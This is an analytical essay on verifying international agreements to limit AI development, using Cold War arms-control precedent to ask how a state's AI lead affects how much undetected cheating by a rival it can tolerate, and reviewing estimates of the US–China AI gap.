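# How a state's lead in AI affects how much undetected cheating by a rival it can tolerate

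## Limits on AI and the problem of undetected cheating

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence, much as Cold War treaties limited nuclear missiles. They usually do so because they consider the technology dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose control of the most capable systems, and that these systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. The usual obstacle to an agreement is distrust, because a state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on may end up weaker than if it had never signed, and no known method of checking would catch every breach.

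A government considering an agreement to limit AI has to judge how much undetected cheating it could tolerate. This plausibly depends on whether it is ahead of its rival in AI, and by how much. A state with a long lead could stay ahead despite some cheating, but a state that is level with its rival or behind it would have no such margin.

### What an agreement would limit

Developers create AI models through training runs, which use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers that make up a model until it performs well. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also takes chips. Bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so a common proposal is to cap the total number of calculations in a training run.

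States could also limit the chips themselves, by agreeing how many each may own or where it may keep them. Or they could try to slow capability research, the work of finding better methods and building stronger models, and test each other's systems to check that progress stays slow. But a state could submit an old model for testing and withhold its best one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that one of the main difficulties is making sure the right model is tested. They add that the science of testing models is still in its early stages.

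A limit on the size of training runs is an indirect way to restrict dangerous AI development. Scher and Thiergart would ideally restrict it directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's case that its system is safe. They propose limiting training size instead because nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to write such a rule. Baker and colleagues similarly note that even conclusive proof that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of calculations would not show whether that limit keeps anyone safe.

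Most of the detailed proposals nevertheless focus on compute, the computing capacity used to train, run and research AI systems, which consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. The other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are information. A researcher can carry a better algorithm in their head, whereas ten thousand chips need a building, a power supply and a great deal of money. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes compute easier to control than data or algorithms, and that specialised chips outperform other hardware by so much that a developer cannot easily do without them. Few firms can make these chips, so a monitoring body could start counting them at the factory.

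### How one state would check on another

Verification is any process that the parties to an agreement use to judge whether the others are keeping it. A state can do some of this alone. Its satellites can photograph construction sites and power lines, and its intelligence services can recruit sources and intercept messages. Harack and colleagues think that such methods can show in broad terms what a rival is doing, such as how much it is investing in data centres, but are of limited use for finding out what its chips are calculating. A state needs its rival's cooperation to find that out.

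Cooperating governments would first declare their data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras, so that they would notice if any were removed. Scher and Thiergart say that states could start this immediately, provided they let the inspectors in. A less intrusive alternative is to have each chip report its location, which servers around the world could check by timing how long the chip takes to respond. The weak point is the secret cryptographic key the chip uses to sign its responses, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

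Knowing where chips are does not show how they are being used, so the proposals add a kind of bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre holds 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator logs every job, and inspectors check the log, for instance by re-running a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If they can confirm what 95 per cent of the chip-hours were used for, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needed five million chip-hours would not fit into that gap, but it could be spread across fourteen such data centres in one month or run in a single data centre over fourteen months.

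States could also restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart favour a cap on the data that can flow in and out of a small group of chips, say 128. Text going to and from users needs little capacity, so the group could still serve a finished model, but it could not exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups.

All of this concerns declared chips. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared chips as a separate task that relies more on people. Staff at a secret site might blow the whistle or contradict each other in interviews, and foreign intelligence services might find a source among them. Satellite images also help, but Baker and colleagues consider them a supplement to their main layers of verification.

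### Why some cheating would go unseen

A state can prove that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but to prove that it has no others it would have to open the whole country to inspection. Counting every chip in a declared building reveals nothing directly about undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart consider covert data centres hard enough to detect that they prefer to track chips from the factory. This works for chips made after tracking begins, but those already sold have to be found first, and smugglers may divert some later. Estimates of how many chips a state could hide, and for how long, differ considerably.

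Technical progress also makes verification harder. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres share one run. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a run that the agreement forbids, so monitors might have to watch fairly small facilities as well as the largest ones. Algorithms are also improving, which gets more capability out of the same chips. A number of unaccounted-for chips that was harmless when the states signed the agreement could therefore be enough to train a dangerous model some years later.

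Harack and colleagues judge that states could not now verify compliance with rules on what data centres may compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This forecast is more hopeful than it may look, because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that distributed training will work with little loss and that algorithms will improve quickly. But it also depends on building special verification hardware, and on armies and intelligence agencies accepting that hardware in places where they do secret work. A state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal things that make it less secure.

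Because each detection tool is imperfect, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers that they call largely independent: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If, for illustration, each layer missed a given violation half the time and the misses were unrelated, all six would miss it about once in 64 cases. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and, to some extent, national intelligence all depend on somebody inside the secret programme talking or lying badly. A small and loyal staff might defeat all three at once. If those three layers always failed together, they would count as only one, and the chance of missing the violation would rise to one in 16. Baker and colleagues also expect a determined state to be able to get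 around the three technical layers until much more research has gone into them, which would raise the chance to one in two.

The real odds are unknown. They could be much better than these, especially for a large programme with thousands of employees, but nobody who has studied the problem closely claims that detection is certain.

### Late discovery, no discovery, and states outside the agreement

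An undetected violation is a breach of an agreed limit that the other side does not discover in time to respond, so the term includes some breaches that are discovered late. For example, a secret training run might last six months. If the rival discovers it in the second month, it can demand that the run stop, or it can restart its own programme, and the cheater has gained little. By the eighth month, the model already exists. The cheater can copy it to other sites, and inspectors cannot remove its engineers' knowledge of how to build it. A rival that finds out then still learns its relative position and can start trying to catch up.

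If the rival never discovers the cheating, the cheater can carry out one secret run after another while the rival keeps observing the limit. The cheater's gain is then limited only by the size of the hidden programme and how long the agreement lasts. If the rival discovers the cheating late, the gain is limited to roughly what the hidden programme can achieve before it is found. The two cases call for different kinds of safety margin, and an estimate of the chance of detection is of little use unless it gives a date by which detection would happen.

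Unlike undetected cheating, openly turning inspectors away gives other states a warning. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define such a refusal as a breach in itself.

A state that never signed the agreement cannot cheat on it. It is free to train any AI it likes, and the parties have no right to inspect it, so they must rely on satellites and spies to monitor it. For a party worried about losing its position, the effect may be much the same as cheating, since a rival is advancing while the agreement limits the party's own progress. But the parties have no promise to enforce, so they can only persuade the outsider to join or try to stop it from getting chips.

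In practice the distinction is not always clear, because a state can use chips in another state's territory. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A party to an AI treaty could likewise rent computing power from a country outside it, and so cheat where the treaty's inspectors could not go.

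### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No treaty limits AI development. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far only held talks. Their last official AI dialogue before 2026 was in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume the dialogue, and in September their officials held a first exchange on AI as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

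Later that month the two presidents met in Washington, where they established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). (The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI"; Trump dislikes the word "artificial".) If one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, for example, the first country's government could use the channel to explain that this was not an attack. The channel does not limit either country's AI development. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

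Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It remains unclear whether the new dialogue held a formal session there.

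Bessent reported the most definite result, telling CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Compliance would also be especially hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect the verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

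A treaty with real limits on AI is thus hypothetical. Its drafters would face a problem that Cold War negotiators knew well, which is that some cheating may go undetected. Those negotiators signed treaties without perfect detection. They asked whether verification was adequate, meaning roughly that it would expose any breach large enough to matter while there was still time to respond. For AI, nobody has settled how large a breach would have to be to matter, or how much undetected cheating each side could tolerate, and the answers may differ between the two sides.

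## The argument that a lead buys tolerance

American strategists faced the same question about nuclear missiles around 1960. Because the Soviet Union was a closed country, inspectors could never have been sure of finding every weapon hidden there. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), argued that cheating matters less when the forces both sides openly keep are large. Ten secret missiles could be decisive against a country that had given up all of its own, but a country that still had a thousand could largely ignore them.

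Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, had already turned a similar idea into a rule for designing treaties. In an essay for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*, he wrote that the minimum safe size of a nuclear force depends on how many missiles a rival could hide without much danger of detection. Better inspection reduces that number, and so reduces the minimum. States could therefore start with large forces and light inspection, then cut the forces as inspection improved. The fewer arms a treaty permits, the more inspection it needs, a relation that arms controllers came to call the Wiesner curve.

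Wiesner gave an example in which each side keeps 200 missiles in concrete shelters. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all but ten of the other side's missiles, an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles, assuming half of them land within a mile of their targets. It could hold only 200 of these openly, so it would have to hide 800. Wiesner thought inspectors would notice a build-up of that size without much effort.

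Inspectors also would not have to find all 800 missiles, because finding one would be enough to expose the breach. If they had a 3 per cent chance of finding each hidden missile, independently of the others (an invented figure), they would miss a secret force of five entirely about 86 per cent of the time, but would find at least one missile out of a hundred about 95 per cent of the time. Such light inspection would usually miss small violations but catch large ones, which is enough for a state that fears only the large ones. It would probably work less well for AI, because a secret programme might occupy only one or two buildings, giving inspectors far fewer chances to find it.

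Wiesner warned his readers to be suspicious of such calculations because they depend heavily on the missiles' accuracy. In a simpler case from the same essay, a warhead must land within half a mile of its target to destroy it, and half of all missiles do so. Firing four missiles at each target then destroys about 94 per cent of the targets, so an attacker would need 800 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to about a dozen. But if engineers halved the typical miss distance, the standard formula for aiming errors implies that one missile per target would do just as well. Without any cheating, the 200 missiles that the treaty allowed would then be enough for the attack, and neither side could tolerate any hidden ones.

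### Which violations matter

American officials later used similar reasoning to defend treaties in the Senate. In 1979 Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, argued for the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He said verification was adequate if the United States could identify cheating "on a large enough scale to pose a significant risk" and "in time to mount a sufficient response". In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, said of the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles that the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Under both tests, a violation is a reason to reject a treaty only if it is large enough to matter and the victim could not respond in time.

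Neither test sets a numerical threshold, and governments have tended to choose one politically. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both figures were judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

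This also gives opponents of a treaty an easy way to block it. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls adequacy essentially subjective. It cites the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Other analysts thought such a ban would be highly verifiable, and one study of the administration's position concluded that many of the officials concerned opposed any such agreement. An official who wants to reject a limit on AI could likewise always imagine a secret programme large enough to be intolerable.

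Stephen Meyer's *Verification and risk in arms control* (1984) criticises the view that a treaty must be fully verifiable to be worth signing. Meyer proposes comparing the threat from undetected cheating under the treaty with the threat from unconstrained military activity without it. For example, a treaty that let a rival hide 50 missiles might still be better than no treaty if the rival would otherwise build 500 openly.

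Tolerance here means the largest undetected violation a state could suffer and still prefer the agreement to no agreement, a definition that follows Meyer's comparison. A state's tolerance therefore depends partly on what it and its rival would do without an agreement.

### From large forces to a lead

In Wiesner's example, neither side is ahead. Each has 200 missiles and can absorb some cheating because it needs only enough surviving missiles to retaliate. Unlike a sufficient arsenal, a lead can belong to only one side. Daley makes the related point that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the two sides might have no comparable reason for restraint. SALT I may be a closer Cold War precedent, since the 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States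 while the Americans led in warheads.

The political scientist Robert Jervis came closer to the argument about AI in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that the steps one state takes to protect itself often make others less safe. Jervis argued that some states are better placed to escape it because they could survive being cheated in a bargain. They have time and room for error, so they can trust others more readily and wait for clear evidence before they respond.

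One of his examples is the American debate over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union get ahead. Supporters thought that coming second would almost certainly be a catastrophe. Both camps could have agreed on how advanced each country's research was and still disagreed about the programme, because they differed on how dangerous it would be to be behind. The same disagreement could easily arise over AI.

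### The argument as an inequality

Applied to AI, the argument is that a leading state can put up with secret progress by its rival as long as this would not use up too much of its lead. One can write it as an inequality:

**G ≤ L − E − R**

G is the largest gain the rival could make before the leader discovered it and responded. L is the leader's estimate of its lead, E is the amount by which that estimate might be too high, and R is a reserve the leader will not give up. All four are measured in months of progress. The right-hand side is the margin the leader can count on.

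In an invented example, a state believes it is eight months ahead, accepts that it might be wrong by three months, and wants to stay at least two months ahead whatever happens. It can then tolerate a secret gain of up to three months, because 8 − 3 − 2 = 3. Even if its estimate was three months too high and its true lead was only five months, it would still be two months ahead after the rival's secret gain.

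Now suppose that the estimated lead is halved to four months and the other figures stay the same. The result is minus one, so the state can tolerate no secret gain. Even if the rival is honest, the state's true lead could be as short as one month, which is less than the reserve it wants. With these figures, any estimated lead of five months or less gives no tolerance, and each month beyond five adds one month of tolerance.

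A state that is behind has no margin to lose, so the test gives it no tolerance either. It might care a great deal whether it is four months behind or twelve, but the inequality gives the same result in both cases.

Better information is as useful to the leader as a longer lead. If the state with the eight-month lead could use its intelligence services to reduce the possible error from three months to one, it could tolerate a secret gain of five months instead of three without improving its own AI. The calculation is deliberately cautious, since it assumes that the leader has overestimated its lead by the full three months and that the rival has gained as much as it could. A government willing to take some risk might accept a larger gain.

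The inequality also implies how quickly inspectors would have to work. Suppose a hidden programme closed the gap by half a month for every month it ran. It would take six months to gain three months, so the state with the eight-month lead would have to discover the programme and respond within six months. If its lead were eleven months, it could tolerate a gain of six months, so it would have a year. This resembles Wiesner's rule, except that a longer lead, rather than a larger force, makes up for weaker inspection.

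A leader that can tolerate some cheating could ask for less access to its rival's territory. This could make an agreement easier to reach, because the weaker side sometimes has good reason to keep inspectors out. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could freely photograph each other's territory. SIPRI points out that the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where the targets were. The flights would have supplied that information. Because the two sides' forces were so unequal, openness could have endangered the weaker side, and the Soviet Union refused.

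But the rival would have no margin of its own, so by the same test it would need to be almost certain that the leader was not cheating. If both governments reasoned this way, the leader would need only light inspection of its rival but would have to accept very strict inspection in return, which it might well refuse.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on five premises:

1. Cheating harms the leader only by changing its position relative to the rival.
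2. The leader knows the size of its lead within some bounds.
3. There is a limit to how much the rival could gain in secret.
4. The leader can respond before the rival's gain has used up the margin.
5. Nothing else uses up the margin.

The premise about relative position fits badly with the usual reason for limiting AI, which is that the technology is dangerous. If a secret training run produced a model that its developers could not control, the leader might suffer as much as anyone, so an eight-month lead would not let it tolerate that kind of violation. The inequality applies instead to the fear that a rival will use secret progress to overtake the leader.

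An error about the lead can be hard to distinguish from a secret gain. Anything the rival has hidden when the agreement starts makes the leader overestimate its lead, while anything the rival adds later counts as cheating. Wiesner worried more about old stocks of nuclear material than about new production. He reported that physical evidence of past production would leave an uncertainty equivalent to between 50 and 500 large nuclear weapons. The upper figure is more than twice the size of the missile force in his example. He therefore wanted states to keep a small nuclear force at least until they had considerable confidence in the inspectors. Inspectors who watched only for new violations would not have solved this problem, and in AI they would miss a model that the rival had finished before the agreement began.

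Some countries can probably hide larger gains than others. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Moscow could learn much of what it needed to know about American compliance from the press and congressional hearings. American officials had no comparable sources in the Soviet Union. If the same is true of the United States and China today, China could hide more, so the United States would need a longer lead than China would to be equally tolerant. But the leading American AI developers are private companies with secrets of their own, so the difference in what each side can hide may be smaller than it was for missiles.

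The leader also has to be able to respond in time. Discovering a finished model gives it, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". Even an early warning is useless to a state that has sold its chips and lost its researchers. Wiesner suggested that states facing the equivalent problem with missiles could, in the early years of an agreement, put their surplus weapons in depots under international supervision instead of destroying them, and take them back if the agreement collapsed. States that limited AI could perhaps store surplus chips in the same way, though keeping a research team together without letting it do its research would be harder.

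Finally, a rival can catch up without breaking any rule, by reading the leader's published research, hiring its staff or copying its products. In the example with the eight-month lead, a rival that gained three months in these ways would remove all of the leader's tolerance for cheating. Theft could have the same effect, whether or not the agreement prohibited it. A leader signing a ten-year agreement therefore needs to know how large its lead will be in later years, as well as at the start.

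### Whether cheating would hurt and whether it would pay

The inequality covers only the question of tolerance, which is whether cheating would hurt the victim. People often confuse this with deterrence, which depends on whether the cheater would benefit.

A lead can make a rival's cheating less harmful without making it less likely. A leader that is eight months ahead might be able to absorb a secret gain of three months, but those three months could still be valuable to the rival's companies or army. If the rival also expects the leader to ignore breaches that do little harm, it has less to fear from being caught, so a long lead may make small violations more likely. By contrast, a state that is level with its rival could be badly hurt by cheating and yet be fairly safe from it, if the rival thinks the risk and consequences of being caught outweigh the gain.

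Cold War negotiators sometimes talked past each other because of this. Wiesner described a disagreement about whether a disarmed world would need an international military force. Western governments said it would, because one state could secretly build a nuclear force before the others had time to rebuild theirs. The Soviets replied that others would detect the effort in time, and that great powers would keep to a treaty as long as they preferred it to an arms race. Wiesner had some sympathy with the second point, because he found it hard to believe that a state would scrap much of its own force and then do something that would restart the race. This is a reason to think cheating is unlikely, but it does not make a state any safer if its rival cheats anyway.

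The two American tests differ slightly here. Brown's covers only whether the United States would be safe, while Nitze's mention of denying the other side its benefit also covers the cheater's incentives, though only for militarily significant violations.

Deterrence can also call for a different kind of inspection. American officials wanted verification systems to give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used a simple mathematical model to show that a system with more ambiguous evidence could still be better, because it might deter more violations and raise fewer false alarms. A leader concerned only with its margin needs to know the largest violation that inspectors could miss. If it also wants to discourage cheating, it has to consider how a government deciding whether to cheat would see the inspections.

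### Confidence in the American lead

Kyle Chan made a present-day form of the argument in a report by the news agency AFP, which The Straits Times published in November 2026. Chan said that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more leeway to approve talks with China. This is a much weaker claim than the inequality, because talks do not limit anything, so there is no cheating to tolerate. The claim is also about Trump's confidence in the lead, which could give him leeway even if the lead were much smaller than he thinks.

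The middle of the range Trump has given for the American lead is 15 months. If that figure is accurate to within three months and the United States keeps the two-month reserve from the example, it could tolerate a secret Chinese gain of up to ten months (15 − 3 − 2), which would be enough for an agreement with quite weak inspection. But the range is a politician's estimate of his own country's lead, and the true error could be much larger than three months.

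Trump also gave the American lead as his reason for not slowing AI development. A leading state might think this way because, according to Daley, a state that expects a large lead in AI to become permanent and decisive has no incentive to join even a monitoring scheme that only provides warning, since warning would help its rival. On Meyer's comparison, such a state has little to fear from unconstrained competition, so it might reject an agreement over a small amount of cheating that it could easily survive.

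## How well the size of an AI lead can be known

Trump's estimate that the United States leads China by 12 to 18 months is higher than most published estimates. Analysts who compare the two countries' AI models tend to put the gap between three and nine months, and they disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. They disagree partly because some count the months between comparable models, others compare test scores, and a few compare the countries' computing power.

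### Months between comparable models

The inequality expresses the lead in months. The most direct way to measure it is to find the American model that the best Chinese model roughly matches and count the months between their releases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this in April 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

It borrowed a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has a capability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

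**1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The agency chose the capability and difficulty values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated capability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

The agency later used the same approach on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months.

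Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its own index. Chinese models trailed American ones on that index by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025. The gap was never less than four months and once reached 14.

The range is this wide partly because a gap measured this way grows by a day for every day that passes without a better Chinese model, then drops when one appears. CAISI made both of its estimates just after a Chinese release, when the gap was near its shortest.

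### Gaps in test scores

Newspapers often report differences in scores instead, which make the two countries look almost level. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in April 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower six months earlier.

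These percentages are hard to interpret. For example, on the Arena leaderboard, people vote between models' answers, and the models get scores similar to chess ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The 54-point difference is 3.6 per cent of the higher score, but the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the difference would fall to 2.2 per cent, yet voters would still prefer Anthropic's model about 58 per cent of the time (using the usual chess formula).

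On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds on a given task were more than ten times higher. The two comparisons involve different models, but I suspect the difference in tasks matters more. People voting on everyday questions may hardly notice a gap that is very important for difficult programming or hacking.

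The speed of progress also affects how many months a score gap represents. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other models have improved by only 6 points a year. A gap of eight points equals about seven months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi made a similar point about the model Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind, fewer than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

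### Ratios of compute

The American lead looks much larger in compute. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese AI executives named limited computing capacity as one of their main obstacles. American infrastructure is 10 to 100 times larger than China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, though such a wide range makes this a very rough estimate.

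The ratio of two sides' compute is also a poor measure of how good their current models are. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, which came out about two months later. It labels both estimates speculative. If they are right, Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute. It scored only two points higher on Epoch's index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

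Analysts must also decide what to count. Because chips differ so much in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chinese companies have rented chips in other Asian countries, and analysts could count these toward either China or the host country. Any untraced chips would add to China's total. Even a perfect count would include chips that serve customers, which a developer may not be able to spare for research.

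Compute is probably more useful for forecasting the lead than for measuring it, because the chips a country has today help determine the models it can build next year. But no standard method converts the compute ratio into months of lead, so the ratio cannot go directly into the inequality.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Some figures that people quote as China's lag describe open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One such figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The paper compared open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer.

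On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In attacks on simulated computer networks, which take a long series of steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it warns that these findings don't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

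NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* nevertheless presented the finding as evidence that China was catching up in general. The confusion is understandable because both open-weight models in AISI's published results are Chinese. But Chinese companies also build closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4, and American companies release open-weight ones.

As long as the best open-weight model is Chinese, the open-weight lag is an upper limit on China's lag. China could be closer to the frontier than that, because it might have a better model that is closed or unseen. If an American company released the best open-weight model, the open-weight lag could shrink without any progress in China.

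Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. It compares those eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. At a rate of 14 points a year, a gain of eight points would take about seven months. The same gap in scores can therefore equal four, seven or eight months, depending on the conversion. If the leader keeps two months in reserve and makes no allowance for error, its tolerance would be between two and six months.

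### Why the estimates could be wrong

CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only models that developers have released. Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies test a model for three months before releasing it and Chinese companies for one. An eight-month gap between releases would then mean a ten-month gap between finished models. The US government can ask American companies about their unreleased models, but it has no such access in China, where an unreleased model could make the true lead shorter than it appears.

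Many benchmarks have also become too easy to show which model is better. On one set of advanced school mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. An average that included many easy tests would make the gap look smaller than it is.

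Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes mild tuning as standard practice at many companies, which buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Developers can also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance, found that the same model was eight months behind.

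Kimi K3 showed a similar pattern. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

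CAISI is not neutral either. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that its results show a widening gap, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. Choosing the tests in advance prevents CAISI from picking favourable results, but the tests could still favour American strengths.

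Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, also makes a lead harder to measure. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. If the agencies are right, a Chinese model's scores may be accurate and still overstate how well its developer could do without American models to copy. Distillation may also work better for some abilities than others, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results in hacking.

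A single figure for the lead also hides differences between fields. CAISI's measurements put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. A government that mainly fears cyberattacks should use the four-month figure, which gives it two months less tolerance for undetected cheating than the overall figure does.

### How a wide range removes tolerance

Easy benchmarks and tuned models mostly make the follower look better than it is, so the leader underestimates its lead and may reject an agreement it could have survived. The dangerous errors are those that make the follower look worse than it is, because they may lead the leader to sign an agreement it cannot survive. E in the inequality allows for these errors, which can come from an unreleased model or a test that fails to bring out everything a model can do. CAISI found, for instance, that GLM-5.2's mathematics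 scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

*Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind the United States, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). If the United States fully trusted the midpoint of that range, 7.5 months, and kept the two-month reserve from the earlier examples, it could tolerate a secret gain of 5.5 months.

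A cautious government would plan for the low end, 4.5 months below the middle. Its tolerance would then be 7.5 − 4.5 − 2 = 1 month. If it also thought that a Chinese company might have an unreleased model one month better than its public ones, it would have no tolerance left, even though the central estimate had not changed and China had not cheated.

A government could accept some risk instead. If every value between 3 and 12 months were equally likely, the true lead would have a one in five chance of being below 4.8 months. A government willing to take that chance could tolerate a gain of 2.8 months. But the range may partly reflect differences between fields, in which case a government should first decide which field it cares about.

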